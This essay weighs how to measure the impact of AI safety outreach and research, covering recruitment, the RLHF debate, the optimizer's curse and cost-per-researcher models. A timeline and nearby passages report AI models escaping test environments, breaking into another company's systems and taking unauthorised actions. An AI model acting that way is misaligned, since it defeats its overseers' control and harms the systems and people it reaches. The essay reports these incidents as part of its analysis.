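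The evidence on how people enter the field is mostly anecdotal. Three people told Abramovitch they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos, and Trazzi has met people at safety organisations and training programmes who found the subject through his interviews. These reports show that videos can recruit researchers, but not how often, because nobody questioned the millions of viewers who did something else. Some of the recruits would have found the field anyway, through a friend, a book or a university group. About a dozen people who attended one college between 2017 and 2020 now work full-time in AI safety, far more than from other colleges at the same university. One of them takes this as a sign that people pick up the interest from each other. A video could still have recruited the first of them and so led to several careers, even though only one person remembered watching it.

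Outreach can also recruit people to do more outreach. John Sherman had worked in television and video for decades and knew nothing about AI until he read Yudkowsky's article in *TIME*. He now runs the AI Risk Network, one of the channels in Abramovitch's comparison. Counting only the article's readers would miss Sherman's audience. It is even harder to establish whether any of this attention has changed a law or a company's decisions, or to estimate the value of one additional researcher, which could outweigh everything else a video does.

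### What happens to the researcher

Many scientists fear that colleagues will think less of them if they spend time on public outreach. Jensen and colleagues (2008), in *Scientists who engage with society perform better academically*, examined the records of several thousand researchers at the CNRS, France's national research organisation. Those who popularised their work, taught or collaborated with industry were more active academically than those who did not. Outreach had almost no effect on their chances of promotion.

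This is reassuring for Ruth, but it does not mean that outreach would make her a better scientist. Energetic people may do more of everything, and journalists tend to call researchers who already have interesting results. The French researchers also held permanent posts. A safety researcher on a one-year grant has more to lose from spending ten hours a week away from research, because the next funder will look at what she produced that year.

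Publicity might help other scientists find Ruth's papers. Two trials tested this by choosing at random which papers to promote on Twitter. In the first, Luc and colleagues (2021) studied 112 papers on heart and chest surgery. A year later, the promoted papers had gained about three citations on average and the others less than one. Branch and colleagues (2024) ran a larger trial, in which scientists with many followers tweeted 110 papers in the life sciences and left 440 from the same journals and months as controls. People downloaded the promoted papers roughly three times as often just after the tweet. Three years later, these papers had only 7 to 12% more citations than the controls, which could be due to chance. The second trial is the better guide because it was larger and longer, and it suggests that Ruth should not expect extra citations to justify the time she spends on outreach.

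A researcher's credibility with the public matters too. To test whether advocacy damages it, Kotcher and colleagues (2017) showed each of 1,235 Americans one of six Facebook posts by an invented climate scientist. Some posts only reported a finding, while others called for a specific policy. Readers found the scientist about as credible when he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants as when he described his research. He lost credibility only when he called for more nuclear power stations.

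So advocating a policy can make a scientist less believable, depending on the policy. Ruth cannot tell from any similar experiment whether a call to halt AI development would affect credibility more like the limits on carbon dioxide or more like the nuclear power stations. The participants also saw only one post by a stranger, so the experiment could not test whether a researcher who campaigns for years becomes known mainly as a campaigner.

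### How outreach can backfire

Warning people that a technology could be extremely powerful may encourage them to build it. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026), Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*, which brought the risk of extinction from AI to a wide audience, was part of the motivation for founding OpenAI. This is probably the most important known effect of any popular book on AI risk, and it may have been harmful if OpenAI accelerated a dangerous race, as some readers think. Somebody else might have started a similar company anyway. The danger of encouraging development is probably smaller now, because investors everywhere already know about AI and would learn little from another video about its power.

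Frightening messages may also contribute to violence. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written online about existential risk from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages on the chat server of PauseAI, a campaign group. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer argues that decades of warnings about climate change have led to little violence against oil executives, and that organised politics gives angry people a better way to act. We can't tell from one attack how likely another is, but campaigners can avoid making one more likely. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him to lead its public engagement, when clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the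 language.

Political division would do slower damage. If one party adopts AI safety as its cause, the other may reject it and distrust researchers who have appeared in the first party's campaigns. The message experiments are a poor guide to this risk because the online panel that the Observatory and Wilson used is unusually liberal, so a message could work well there and still alienate conservatives. About 74% of the panel's American members preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump, according to a commenter on the Observatory's first study.

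Popular videos can also mislead. A critic of the first AI in Context video complained that viewers would not realise how much the scenario depended on its authors' intuitions, or how many experts disagreed with it. A technical adviser like Ruth could insist on such caveats, but each one takes up time, and viewers already leave, on average, before a third of the video is over.

### Many people or the right people

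A researcher could use the same ten hours to help with a video for a million strangers or to talk to ten carefully chosen people. Under Abramovitch's weights, the choice of audience matters a great deal. If a minute of the US president's attention is worth a billion minutes of a random person's, then the 84 million minutes that people spent watching the first AI in Context video would be worth about five seconds with the president, unless its viewers were more influential than average. Nobody has measured that weight, and the researcher would also have to get the meeting and persuade the president.

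Outreach may achieve more by being selective if a few people make most of the progress on hard problems, as heavy-tailed results in science suggest. Finding one of those people could then be worth more than informing a million others. For this reason, one safety researcher who helped to build the field has stopped trying to recruit large numbers of people and now aims his outreach at the most talented. He also doubts that people who need a softened message or social approval before joining are likely to be among them, although he admits that he needed a lot of social approval himself before he got involved.

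Someone who had hosted about eight retreats for some 60 people interested in AI safety could judge the knowledge of at least half of them, and found that only two understood the core ideas well. This gives some support to recruiting selectively, but the host favored explaining the ideas widely. Picking out the best people takes a lot of resources and is error-prone, while spreading the ideas takes fairly few, and even very talented people may never hear about the problem without broad outreach. A selective recruiter could find the same talented student, but would have to know where to look.

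The better argument for reaching a large audience is political. Alex McCoy, who works for the campaign group Humans First, told Transformer that the AI safety movement will never match the industry's money and influence unless it allies itself with groups of voters. A single network of pro-industry political committees claims to have raised $140 million. On this view, experts who brief a senator in private have little to offer compared with a lobby that can finance an opponent. Senators also need votes, but a campaign has to make voters care enough about AI safety to vote on it. In a 2025 poll that Transformer cites, the risk of extinction ranked last among concerns about AI in every demographic group.

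McCoy and Sherman would therefore start with what already worries people, such as jobs, children and data centres, then lead them to the larger danger. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, thinks this could go badly wrong. A movement that takes up everyone's concerns may drop extinction risk as soon as it has to compromise, and measures that attract supporters, like a ban on new data centres, aren't necessarily good policy. He considers experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation the field's best assets, and fears a badly run popular movement could ruin both.

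Supporters of a mass movement can answer that extinction risk may not get into any law without such allies. The two sides disagree about whether the allies would help advance the issue or abandon it, and no experiment on AI messages provides evidence on this. Leicht accepts that working behind the scenes has drawbacks, and says he has no solution to the gap between insiders and everyone else.

Campaigners also disagree about how blunt to be. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* observes that moderates think a cautious message preserves access to government and industry, while MIRI thinks the public is tired of carefully tested phrases and would respond to a clear one. Each side believes its own message and also thinks it is the more persuasive one. The eleven-point effect of Yudkowsky's *TIME* article suggests that bluntness can persuade ordinary readers, at least for a few minutes, but it isn't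 evidence about the officials and company staff whom the moderates are trying not to alienate.

These audiences also differ in how much they already know. Most of the public has heard few of the arguments, and people like the newcomers at Harvard change their estimates most. But they can influence AI companies only indirectly, through votes, purchases and protests. Staff at the leading companies could act directly, but they have mostly heard the arguments already, and competition gives them a reason to continue anyway. Legislators and their advisers fall in between. They have real power and often know little about the subject, but they have little time, and industry lobbyists compete for it.

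## Why is it hard to see whether safety work has had an effect?

A video channel can count the minutes people spend watching, and a research group can count its papers, but neither number shows whether AI has become safer. People can't observe what would have happened without a piece of research, even though research seems easier to judge than outreach because it leaves behind a method or a test they can examine.

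### Disasters that did not happen

If safety work prevents an accident, the record looks the same as if there was never going to be one. A well-known case is the work to fix computers before the year 2000. Many programs stored years as two digits, so they might have read 2000 as 1900. By common estimates, companies and governments spent several hundred billion dollars correcting them, and very little broke on 1 January 2000.

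Sceptics concluded that much of this spending was a waste. Their best evidence was that Italy, Russia and other countries had made far fewer repairs and also had few failures. Defenders replied that these countries depended less on computers and could use software that suppliers had already corrected for customers elsewhere. They could also point to faults that nobody had repaired in time. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 received wrong results from Down's syndrome tests. This shows that the problem was real, but not that every repair was worth its cost.

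People on both sides of this dispute had evidence to argue about. Engineers could set the clock forward on an unrepaired computer and see what broke, and countries that spent little were a rough comparison group. AI safety researchers can't test a system that nobody has built, and they can't compare our world with one in which nobody did safety research.

Safety researchers can't wait for statistics to show whether their work helped, because the outcomes that worry many of them most, extinction and a permanent loss of human control, have never happened and could happen only once. Suppose the chance of such a catastrophe is 1% a year, and safety work halves it. The chance of getting through ten years is then 95% with the work and 90% without it, so ten years without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence about whether the work helped. It would take nearly 140 years for survival to be even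 twice as likely with the work as without it.

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, measure reliability in "nines". A system that succeeds with probability p has

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

nines, so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. In many settings there is a level of reliability beyond which the remaining risk is acceptable. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that this isn't true of existential risks, because a single failure is permanent, and that each further nine remains very valuable. Unfortunately, each further nine is also harder to observe. If the world is 99.9% safe each year, it has about a 90% chance of surviving a century. At 99.99%, the chance is 99%. Most people would live through the century in either case and see no difference.

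Smaller accidents happen more often, so researchers can learn more from them. But fixing the cause of a small accident may not make a large one less likely, particularly if the large one would come from a much more capable system.

### Late results and replaceable researchers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is probably the most widely used method to come out of AI safety research. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the first model to give answers that score well. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his decision to work on the method between 2017 and 2020.

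The main effects of the work on RLHF came years after it began. Christiano first wrote about the idea in 2015 and joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, where the first experiment went surprisingly well. An early attempt to apply RLHF to language models that year did not look promising enough to expand. A larger team completed its first project on language models in 2019, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. A funder who reviewed the work in 2018 would have seen one good result and one disappointing prototype.

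Christiano wanted RLHF mainly as a step towards supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily judge. In debate, one such method, two AI systems criticise each other's reasoning and a human decides who is right. He expected methods like this to produce interesting results on fairly small language models, but he underestimated the size needed by about two orders of magnitude. He finds this the most compelling argument against his impact, because researchers could have worked on something suited to small models while waiting for larger ones, by which time somebody else would have developed RLHF.

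He had no doubt that somebody would have developed RLHF eventually. He thought John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have used it or something equally good. A critic in the comments replied that Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided the method if colleagues had argued forcefully that it removed an obstacle to selling AI. The critic added that Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused lab that had set up its own RLHF training, and that many of its staff were the same people.

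The answer may therefore depend on whether one researcher or a whole group is deciding. Christiano alone was probably replaceable, because a colleague who shared his views could have done the work. If everyone with those views had refused to work on RLHF, it might have taken much longer to arrive. If his work only made RLHF arrive sooner, its value depends on what other researchers did with the extra time, and they did less than he had hoped.

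### Did human-feedback training make AI safer?

RLHF made language models more likely to follow instructions and less likely to give offensive replies. These changes also made the models more useful and easier to sell. Critics argue that the extra profit brought dangerous AI closer, and that this harm may outweigh the benefit to safety.

Christiano's main defence of developing RLHF is that it is hard to work productively on difficult alignment problems before anyone has implemented the basic solutions. With a working version, researchers could study how RLHF fails instead of guessing, and they could practise turning theory into real systems. He compares avoiding this work to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and people oppose new ones.

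He also doubts that a delay would have helped much, because without RLHF people would have underestimated AI systems for longer and then invested more suddenly once they noticed their mistake. He expects most of the effective safety work to happen when researchers have systems that are close to dangerous, so he doesn't want companies to rush through that stage.

The critic estimated that ChatGPT's success was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and credited most of that success to RLHF. Christiano thought other factors mattered more. ChatGPT was easy for ordinary people to use, and they hadn't realised how good language models already were. He had seen direct comparisons of similar models trained with and without RLHF, and the differences were modest.

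Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, seemed to offer a natural experiment. One outside critic guessed that Microsoft had trained it for a few months with the next best method after RLHF. The critic called its behavior bad enough to make it "economically unviable" and took this as evidence that RLHF had been essential. Another commenter thought Microsoft had just trained it poorly, because earlier models without RLHF hadn't repeated themselves the way Sydney did. Sydney's behavior can't settle the question because nobody outside the company knows how it was made.

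The critic and Christiano disagreed less than it first seemed. The critic was counting all investment in AI, which they put at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2 to 5%. Christiano said he would probably agree with that. He estimated that advanced AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, while the critic thought the delay would have been 8 to 16 weeks. Christiano's "wild" guess was that his own part in RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

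These estimates cover only the lost weeks. The critic also worried that ChatGPT had drawn Microsoft and Google into a race, which might do more harm. Christiano gave no estimate of how much RLHF had reduced the danger, and the dispute depends on that. He accepts that if training on human judgements can never lead to a safe system, most of the benefits he claims are not real. If it can, the benefits may outweigh the loss of a few weeks.

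### Weighing safety gains against capability gains

Hendrycks and Mazeika propose that researchers measure both how much a method improves safety and how much it improves general capabilities, such as accuracy on ordinary tasks. They call the unwanted gains in capability "capabilities externalities".

Suppose a model scores 60 on a safety test and 70 on a test of general capabilities. Two researchers each develop a method that raises the safety score to 70. The first method leaves the general score unchanged, while the second raises it to 80. More capable models often do better on safety tests anyway, so the second model may be no safer than any other model with a general score of 80. Only the first method has clearly improved safety relative to capabilities.

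In tests of anomaly detection, which means recognising inputs unlike those a model has seen before, more accurate image classifiers also tended to do better. But some methods improved anomaly detection without making the classifier much more accurate, so a researcher can make progress on safety that ordinary progress in AI would not have brought.

Hendrycks and Mazeika use training on user preferences as an example of work that can fail this test. Users prefer smarter models, so training a model to please them may make it more capable in general. They suggest teaching models about lasting human values instead. They reject the argument that safety researchers must advance capabilities to study future dangers, since many neglected safety problems can be studied without doing so and the rest of the field will advance capabilities anyway. Christiano would object that researchers who avoid everything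 useful would have little experience of making ideas work in practice.

The proposal helps a researcher choose between two methods, but it would not have settled the dispute over RLHF. The critic was mostly worried about investment and competition, which a model's test scores don't measure. A method could add nothing to general capabilities and still speed up AI development by making a product safe enough to sell.

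### One letter and several pauses

Ruth might hope that outreach has clearer effects than research, since people can see whether a campaign gets what it asks for. On 28 July 2026, employees at leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", and in the following weeks both OpenAI and Anthropic revealed that they had paused some of their training.

The signatories of an open letter included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). They argued that the world might need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages companies and countries from slowing down alone (quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary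 tools.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI models escape from a test environment and break into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company |
| 28 July | Employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" |
| 30 July | Anthropic reports three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems |
| 4 August | The UK AI Security Institute reports unauthorised actions by an Anthropic model during a test |
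| 7 August | OpenAI reveals that it is slowing the release of a new model, Astra |
| 18 August | OpenAI reveals that it paused some training for two weeks |
| 31 August | Anthropic reveals that it paused some training for several weeks |

The letter's signatories did not ask any company to slow down at the time, and the companies gave other reasons for their pauses, so the letter may not have caused them, even though the dates make it look remarkably successful. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* links OpenAI's pause to the Hugging Face break-in and to early evidence that Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability. Astra had played no part in the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), so these were separate reasons for caution. Anthropic told Axios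 that it wanted time to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen its isolated test environments (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

Some of the response probably came before the letter. OpenAI says it paused certain research runs "immediately following" the incident, which it had disclosed by the time the employees published their statement. The measures, better monitoring and stronger isolation, are also what a company would want after its models had escaped, even if no one had signed a letter.

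The companies have an interest in how the pauses are explained, though. An executive may prefer to describe a pause as a careful decision rather than a concession to worried staff. The letter may also have reassured executives that their employees would accept a delay, or that people at rival companies shared their concerns. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites a source who said the Hugging Face incident had started a broader change in how the labs thought about safety. If so, the incident may have both encouraged employees to sign the letter and persuaded executives to pause, in which case the letter may not have influenced the pauses at all.

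The letter's effect is hard to separate from the influence of the companies' leaders, because some of them signed it. When Anthropic revealed its pauses, it publicly backed coordinated pacing, which is closer to what the signatories wanted than the pauses themselves. But Nolan also notes that Anthropic had already argued in June that the world lacked the tools to pace AI development, so the letter could just as well have come from Anthropic's position as caused it.

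Even with complete information about everyone's motives, it might be unclear how much credit the letter deserves. Suppose OpenAI would have paused after either the incident or the letter. Removing one would have changed nothing, so neither had any counterfactual impact, although together they caused the pause. If the pause required both, removing either would have prevented it, so each had the full counterfactual impact. A commenter on Christiano's post gave the example of two co-founders who would not have started a company without each other. Their counterfactual impacts add up to twice the company's impact. Funders who add up the impact claimed by everyone they support can easily count one success several times.

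The wording of the employees' letter may be easier to trace than its effects. In September the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter in which the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called for "coordinated initiatives to pace the frontier of AI development". They probably took the phrase from the employees. However, the "warning shot" they cited was the behaviour of the models, so they might have demanded much the same thing in different words without the employees' letter.

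The people who decided on the pauses could provide better evidence if they were willing to say what they discussed and when. A company whose staff signed the letter but whose models had caused no incident would also be a useful comparison, though it would be a very small sample.

### Citations, adoption and benchmark scores

Funders can't observe the effects of safety work directly, so they often have to judge it by something easier to count, such as citations. In AI safety, as in the rest of science, citations measure attention rather than benefit. Christiano and his critic could agree on how many citations the work on RLHF had received and still disagree about whether it made the world safer.

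Citation counts also leave out a lot of safety work. Transformer describes researchers who publish first on the forum LessWrong or on preprint servers, where their standing may depend on how many likes they get on Twitter. Even excellent work inside companies may never be published. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that communications, policy and legal staff checked papers for anything unflattering, and that this influenced which projects people chose.

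If companies adopt a method, it has had at least some effect, but they have several reasons to adopt one. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) reviews 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It found that 39% were about improving human feedback, 24% were about interpretability, and none were about controlling AI systems that developers don't trust or about risks from interactions between AI systems. The review suggests that companies' choices depend partly on reputation, regulation and whether the research makes their products more useful.

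RLHF makes AI more useful, so its wide adoption is weak evidence that it also makes AI much safer. Judging research by its adoption can also favour work that would have happened anyway. Companies have a strong reason to develop profitable safety methods themselves, so an outside researcher may add more by working on an unprofitable method that companies adopt only after a new law or an accident, even though the researcher would seem to have achieved nothing for years before then.

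Benchmark scores are the most common evidence in published research. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They identified 2,182 as safety papers and recorded the kinds of evidence each used.

| Evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
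| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Only about 17 of the 2,182 safety papers used evidence from systems that people were using. Silva and Oduro, who were mainly interested in whether the field addresses harm to Black people, argue that researchers who only measure models will miss harms to the people those models affect. Without evidence from systems in use, it is also hard to tell whether a method that works on a benchmark works anywhere else.

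These percentages come from titles and abstracts, so they miss evidence that appears only in the body of a paper. The survey also excludes workshops, journals, preprints and company reports, where companies would be most likely to describe their deployed systems. One of the researchers reviewed 131 labels on which a second language model disagreed with the first, and sided with the original label in 73% of cases. Errors of that size could shift the smaller figures, but they could hardly explain a difference between 94% and 1%.

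Researchers have to rely on benchmarks to some extent, because they cannot study a takeover by a deployed AI system that has not happened, and those outside the companies often have no access to company data. Ruth's tests are artificial for the same reason, and are useful if a model that misbehaves in them would also misbehave elsewhere. Good results are less informative to funders than bad ones because, as Krueger argued, tests can reveal danger but cannot prove safety. After the incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic admitted that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for the behaviour it missed, including a hacking exercise that the model can solve only by going beyond its permitted targets.

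### Paying people for what funders can measure

An imperfect measure can do harm once people's pay or grants depend on it. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. For example, a teacher who receives a bonus for pupils' test scores may spend less time encouraging their curiosity.

In the simplest case, an hour on one task is as tiring as an hour on another. Suppose Ruth's funder pays a bonus for each point a model gains on a safety benchmark, but nothing for searching for failures that no benchmark covers. Every hour she moves to the benchmark earns her more money and takes no extra effort. If she cares only about pay, she'll spend all her time on the benchmark, even if the funder values the search more.

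In the general model, the tasks compete less completely, and the best bonus for the measurable task is proportional to

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

B₁ is the value of a little more effort on the measurable task, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasurable one. C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasurable task becomes costlier as she does more of it. If B₁ is 10, B₂ is 15 and the tasks don't compete at all, the expression equals 10. When C₁₂ is half of C₂₂, it falls to 2.5. When they are equal, it is −5, so the funder would do better to discourage work on the benchmark. (The full formula also reduces the bonus when the measure is noisy and the worker dislikes risk.)

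Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a fixed salary can be better than a bonus even when the employer has a good measure of one task. Their conclusion assumes that people will do some work without a bonus, which is plausible for researchers who care about AI safety. Such researchers will also resist a bad incentive to some extent. But they still need grants, and if funders reward papers with benchmark results, researchers who produce them will find it easier to stay in the field.

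The same problem can arise in outreach. If a channel paid everyone according to viewing time, Ruth would earn more by leaving out the caveats that make viewers switch off. Holmström and Milgrom suggest giving tasks that are easy to measure and tasks that are hard to measure to different people. The channel could pay its editor partly by audience size and pay Ruth a flat fee for catching mistakes.

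## How can uncertain and skewed impact be given a value?

Even without a good measure of impact, Ruth and her funders have to estimate what her hours are worth. The standard method is to calculate an expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A project with a 1% chance of doing 1,000 units of good and a 99% chance of doing 1 unit has an expected value of about 11. But someone who ran ten such projects would have about a 90% chance of getting 1 unit from each, and might conclude that the work was worth about a tenth of its expected value.

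### Short records

The same problem arises with real projects, which have more than two possible outcomes. In the log-normal with σ at 2, where 84% of projects fall below the mean, averaging several projects helps little. The average of ten falls below the true mean about three times in four, and the average of 100 still does so nearly two thirds of the time. This happens because a few projects supply so much of the total value, and a short record usually contains none of them. The few records that do contain one usually make the work look far better than it is.

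If Ruth helps with five videos and nothing comes of them, she has therefore learned little about the average value of helping with videos. The same is true of five research projects that nobody used.

She could try to correct for this by estimating the median and σ from her record and calculating the mean from them, but the result is very sensitive to σ. With ten projects and a true σ of 2, her estimate of σ would typically be off by about 0.5. The mean is 3 times the median when σ is 1.5 and 23 times when σ is 2.5. She would also be assuming that the log-normal curve holds well beyond any result she had seen. Other people's results would help more, if they also published their failures.

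### The option that looks best

People who choose between many options tend to make the opposite mistake and overvalue the one they pick. The option with the highest estimate may be the best, but it may have come top because someone overestimated it. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the person choosing should expect to be disappointed even if the estimates have no bias. In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so the option the person picks will usually look better than it is.

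The disappointment shrinks when one option is clearly better than the others. This table gives results for three equally spaced options, with the same size of error.

| Gap between neighbouring options | Chance of choosing the best | Expected disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

The 2006 paper understated the problem because of a faulty simulation. It gave a disappointment of only 0.22 for a gap of 1. Smith and Winkler (2007) published the corrected figures above.

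The overestimate also grows with the number of options. If a funder compares 100 equally good proposals, the highest estimate will be about 2.5 standard deviations too high. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1 on a natural-log scale, that proposal will look about 12 times as valuable as it is.

The remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is what someone would believe about the project before seeing the estimate. Suppose that the true values of projects follow a bell curve on a log scale, centred on the typical project, with standard deviation τ. The estimate adds a random error with standard deviation s. The best guess for the logarithm of a project's value, relative to the typical project, is then the logarithm of the estimate multiplied by

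τ² / (τ² + s²).

If a funder estimates that a video series will do 100 times as much good as the typical project, and the prior and the error are equally wide, this fraction is one half. The base-10 logarithm of 100 is 2, and half of that is 1, so the corrected value is 10 times that of the typical project. If the error is twice as wide as the prior, the fraction is one fifth and the corrected value is about 2.5 times that of the typical project, while an error half as wide as the prior gives about 40 times.

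These corrected values are medians, so the true value is as likely to be higher as lower. The expected value is larger than the median because the distribution has a long upper tail. If τ and s are both 2, the expected value of the series is 27 times that of the typical project. But the average project is worth 7.4 times the typical one, so the funder should expect the series to do only 3.7 times as much good as an average project.

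Smith and Winkler call this kind of correction "disciplined skepticism". It depends on knowing how much the true values vary and how large the errors are, and critics in effective altruism object that both numbers would be guesses for poorly understood work. A partial answer is to estimate the prior from the options themselves, which statisticians call hierarchical Bayesian analysis. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used this method. If a funder's estimates for 50 projects have a standard deviation of 2.8 on a log scale, and the errors have a standard deviation of 2, the true values must have a standard deviation of about √(2.8² − 2²), or 1.96. The funder still needs to know the size of the errors. Asking several people to estimate the same project gives some idea of this, but doesn't reveal mistakes they all share.

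The correction lowers the estimates, but it can change their order only if some are less reliable than others. *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises this concern about comparing causes, because people are far less certain about the value of AI safety research than about the short-term benefits of giving cash to poor people.

Ruth could face the same problem. Suppose she estimates that her research will do 30 times as much good as a typical project and the video series 100 times as much. If the prior has a standard deviation of 2 for both, and the error is 1 for research and 4 for the series, the corrected medians are 15 for research and 2.5 for the series, which reverses their order. The expected values are closer, at 23 and 12, because a very uncertain project keeps more of its chance of huge success. With a wider prior, the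 series could come out ahead again.

### Quality-adjusted research years

To compare projects, a funder needs a common unit. In 2023, researchers built models for the Center for AI Safety that measure programmes' value in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* defines one QARY as 2,000 hours of work, or one year, by a research scientist of average ability for the machine learning community. The scientist works now, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making models resist inputs designed to fool them).

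Other research counts for more or less than this. A professor counts as ten scientists, and an engineer or PhD student as a tenth of one. The expected QARYs from one person are

scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫ (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt,

where the integral runs over 60 years. The benefit of a programme is the total for its participants with the programme, minus the total without it.

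In the simplest example, a programme spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and would then work for 58 years. The programme would lead them to work on adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant to safety. Each student therefore adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, the programme adds 11.6, and a million dollars spent this way would add 58.

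The models apply the same method to real programmes. One programme paid stipends to undergraduates who did research on machine learning safety. Under the model's assumptions, a $50,000 budget could support about 24 students. The programme's estimated benefit changed enormously as the modellers added more factors.

| Factors included so far | QARYs |
|---|---|
| Cost and number of students | 28 |
| Chance of becoming a researcher, and type of post | 130 |
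| Ability and relevance of the research | 900 |
| Productivity, leaving the field and time discount | 17 |

The last step reduced the total about fiftyfold, mainly because students do most of their research years later. The modellers treated research as 20% less valuable for each year of delay, so a year of research that begins eight years from now counts for 17% of one that begins today. They argued that new research fields often grow exponentially, so someone who joins early has more influence. But better AI models and concepts might make later safety research more useful. If research instead became 20% more valuable each year, that same year of research would be worth about 26 times as much as in the model.

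The final figure of 17 QARYs is equivalent to 340 per million dollars. In the same model, a summer course that the Center had already discontinued produced only 19 per million. Funding an excellent scientist for one year to work on trojans (hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off in an AI model) cost $500,000 and produced 84 QARYs, or 170 per million. Funding an excellent PhD student for five years produced 8.7 QARYs.

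Readers asked how one scientist could produce 84 years of research in a year. The modellers had assumed that this scientist was ten times as able as the average researcher and that trojans were ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. Multiplying the two gives 100, which discounting for time and productivity reduced to 84. The PhD student worked five times as long but counted as a tenth of a scientist, was about half as productive as at the peak of a career, and did much of the work later. Another reader found that every ability seemed to be set to 1 in the published code and asked where the factor of ten came from.

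Whether stipends or scientists look better therefore depends on the assumed ability and relevance. If the scientist were 30 times as able as average instead of ten, funding one would produce about 500 QARYs per million dollars and beat the stipends. The modellers warned that most of their inputs came "second-hand following a short moment of thought", and that reasonable views about relevance could change a programme's value a thousandfold. A companion model estimated that a single $5,200 social event at a machine learning conference was worth 150 QARYs, almost twice as much as the scientist's year. That estimate rests on the assumption that the event would make a few hundred people's research very slightly more relevant.

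QARYs are still useful because anyone who disagrees with an input can change it and see how much the answer changes. But they count only technical research. A video that persuaded a minister to regulate AI would score zero unless it also affected how much research people did.

### What a recruit costs

A simpler approach is to divide a programme's cost by the number of researchers it creates. AI Safety Camp, which brings newcomers together for short research projects, hired a firm whose directors had attended the camp to assess its impact. The firm traced 101 participants from three online camps and found that 21 of them first published work on AI or AI safety after the camp. It then excluded those who already had research experience in related fields, which left eight people (7.9% of the 101) whose careers the camp had plausibly redirected.

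The assessment used a range of 5 to 10% for this share and a cost of $60,000 to $300,000 per 100 participants, and estimated a cost of $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher. The most favourable combination of these figures gives $6,000, and the least favourable gives $60,000. In the assessment's survey, four people said the camp had been pivotal. If nobody who ignored the survey would have said the same, the share falls to 1.6% and the cost per new researcher rises to about $38,000 to $190,000.

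Even the higher figures are low compared with the $80,000 a year that the assessment estimates for a grant supporting an existing researcher, but a recruit also needs a salary. If a university or company pays it, the funder that paid for the camp gets the research almost free. If the camp's funder pays it instead, each new researcher adds $80,000 a year to its costs, so recruiting more people is useful only if the funder has money left after supporting the good researchers it already knows about.

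The assessor also tried converting the result into QARYs. Ten years of research from a recruit who cost $30,000 would be 333 QARYs per million dollars. After a commenter objected, the assessor applied the 20% annual discount and assumed that only half of the recruits would become scientists, which cut the estimate to about 75. A three-year delay before recruits started work would halve it. This puts the camp well below the stipends, but the two estimates rest on such different assumptions about ability and relevance that the comparison is of little use.

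### Is one recruit worth a career?

Recruiting can be a good use of Ruth's time, since persuading someone may take only a few hours and a research career is long. Supporters of field-building sometimes go further and argue that recruiting one researcher does as much good as a whole research career of one's own. If Ruth can recruit several people, it would then be a waste for her to do research herself. This argument assumes that each recruit is as good as Ruth, would not have entered the field without her, and does not take a post that someone else would have filled equally well.

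Here is what happens to a ten-year career under less generous assumptions. All the numbers are invented except the 20% discount.

| Assumption | Years of Ruth's current research |
|---|---|
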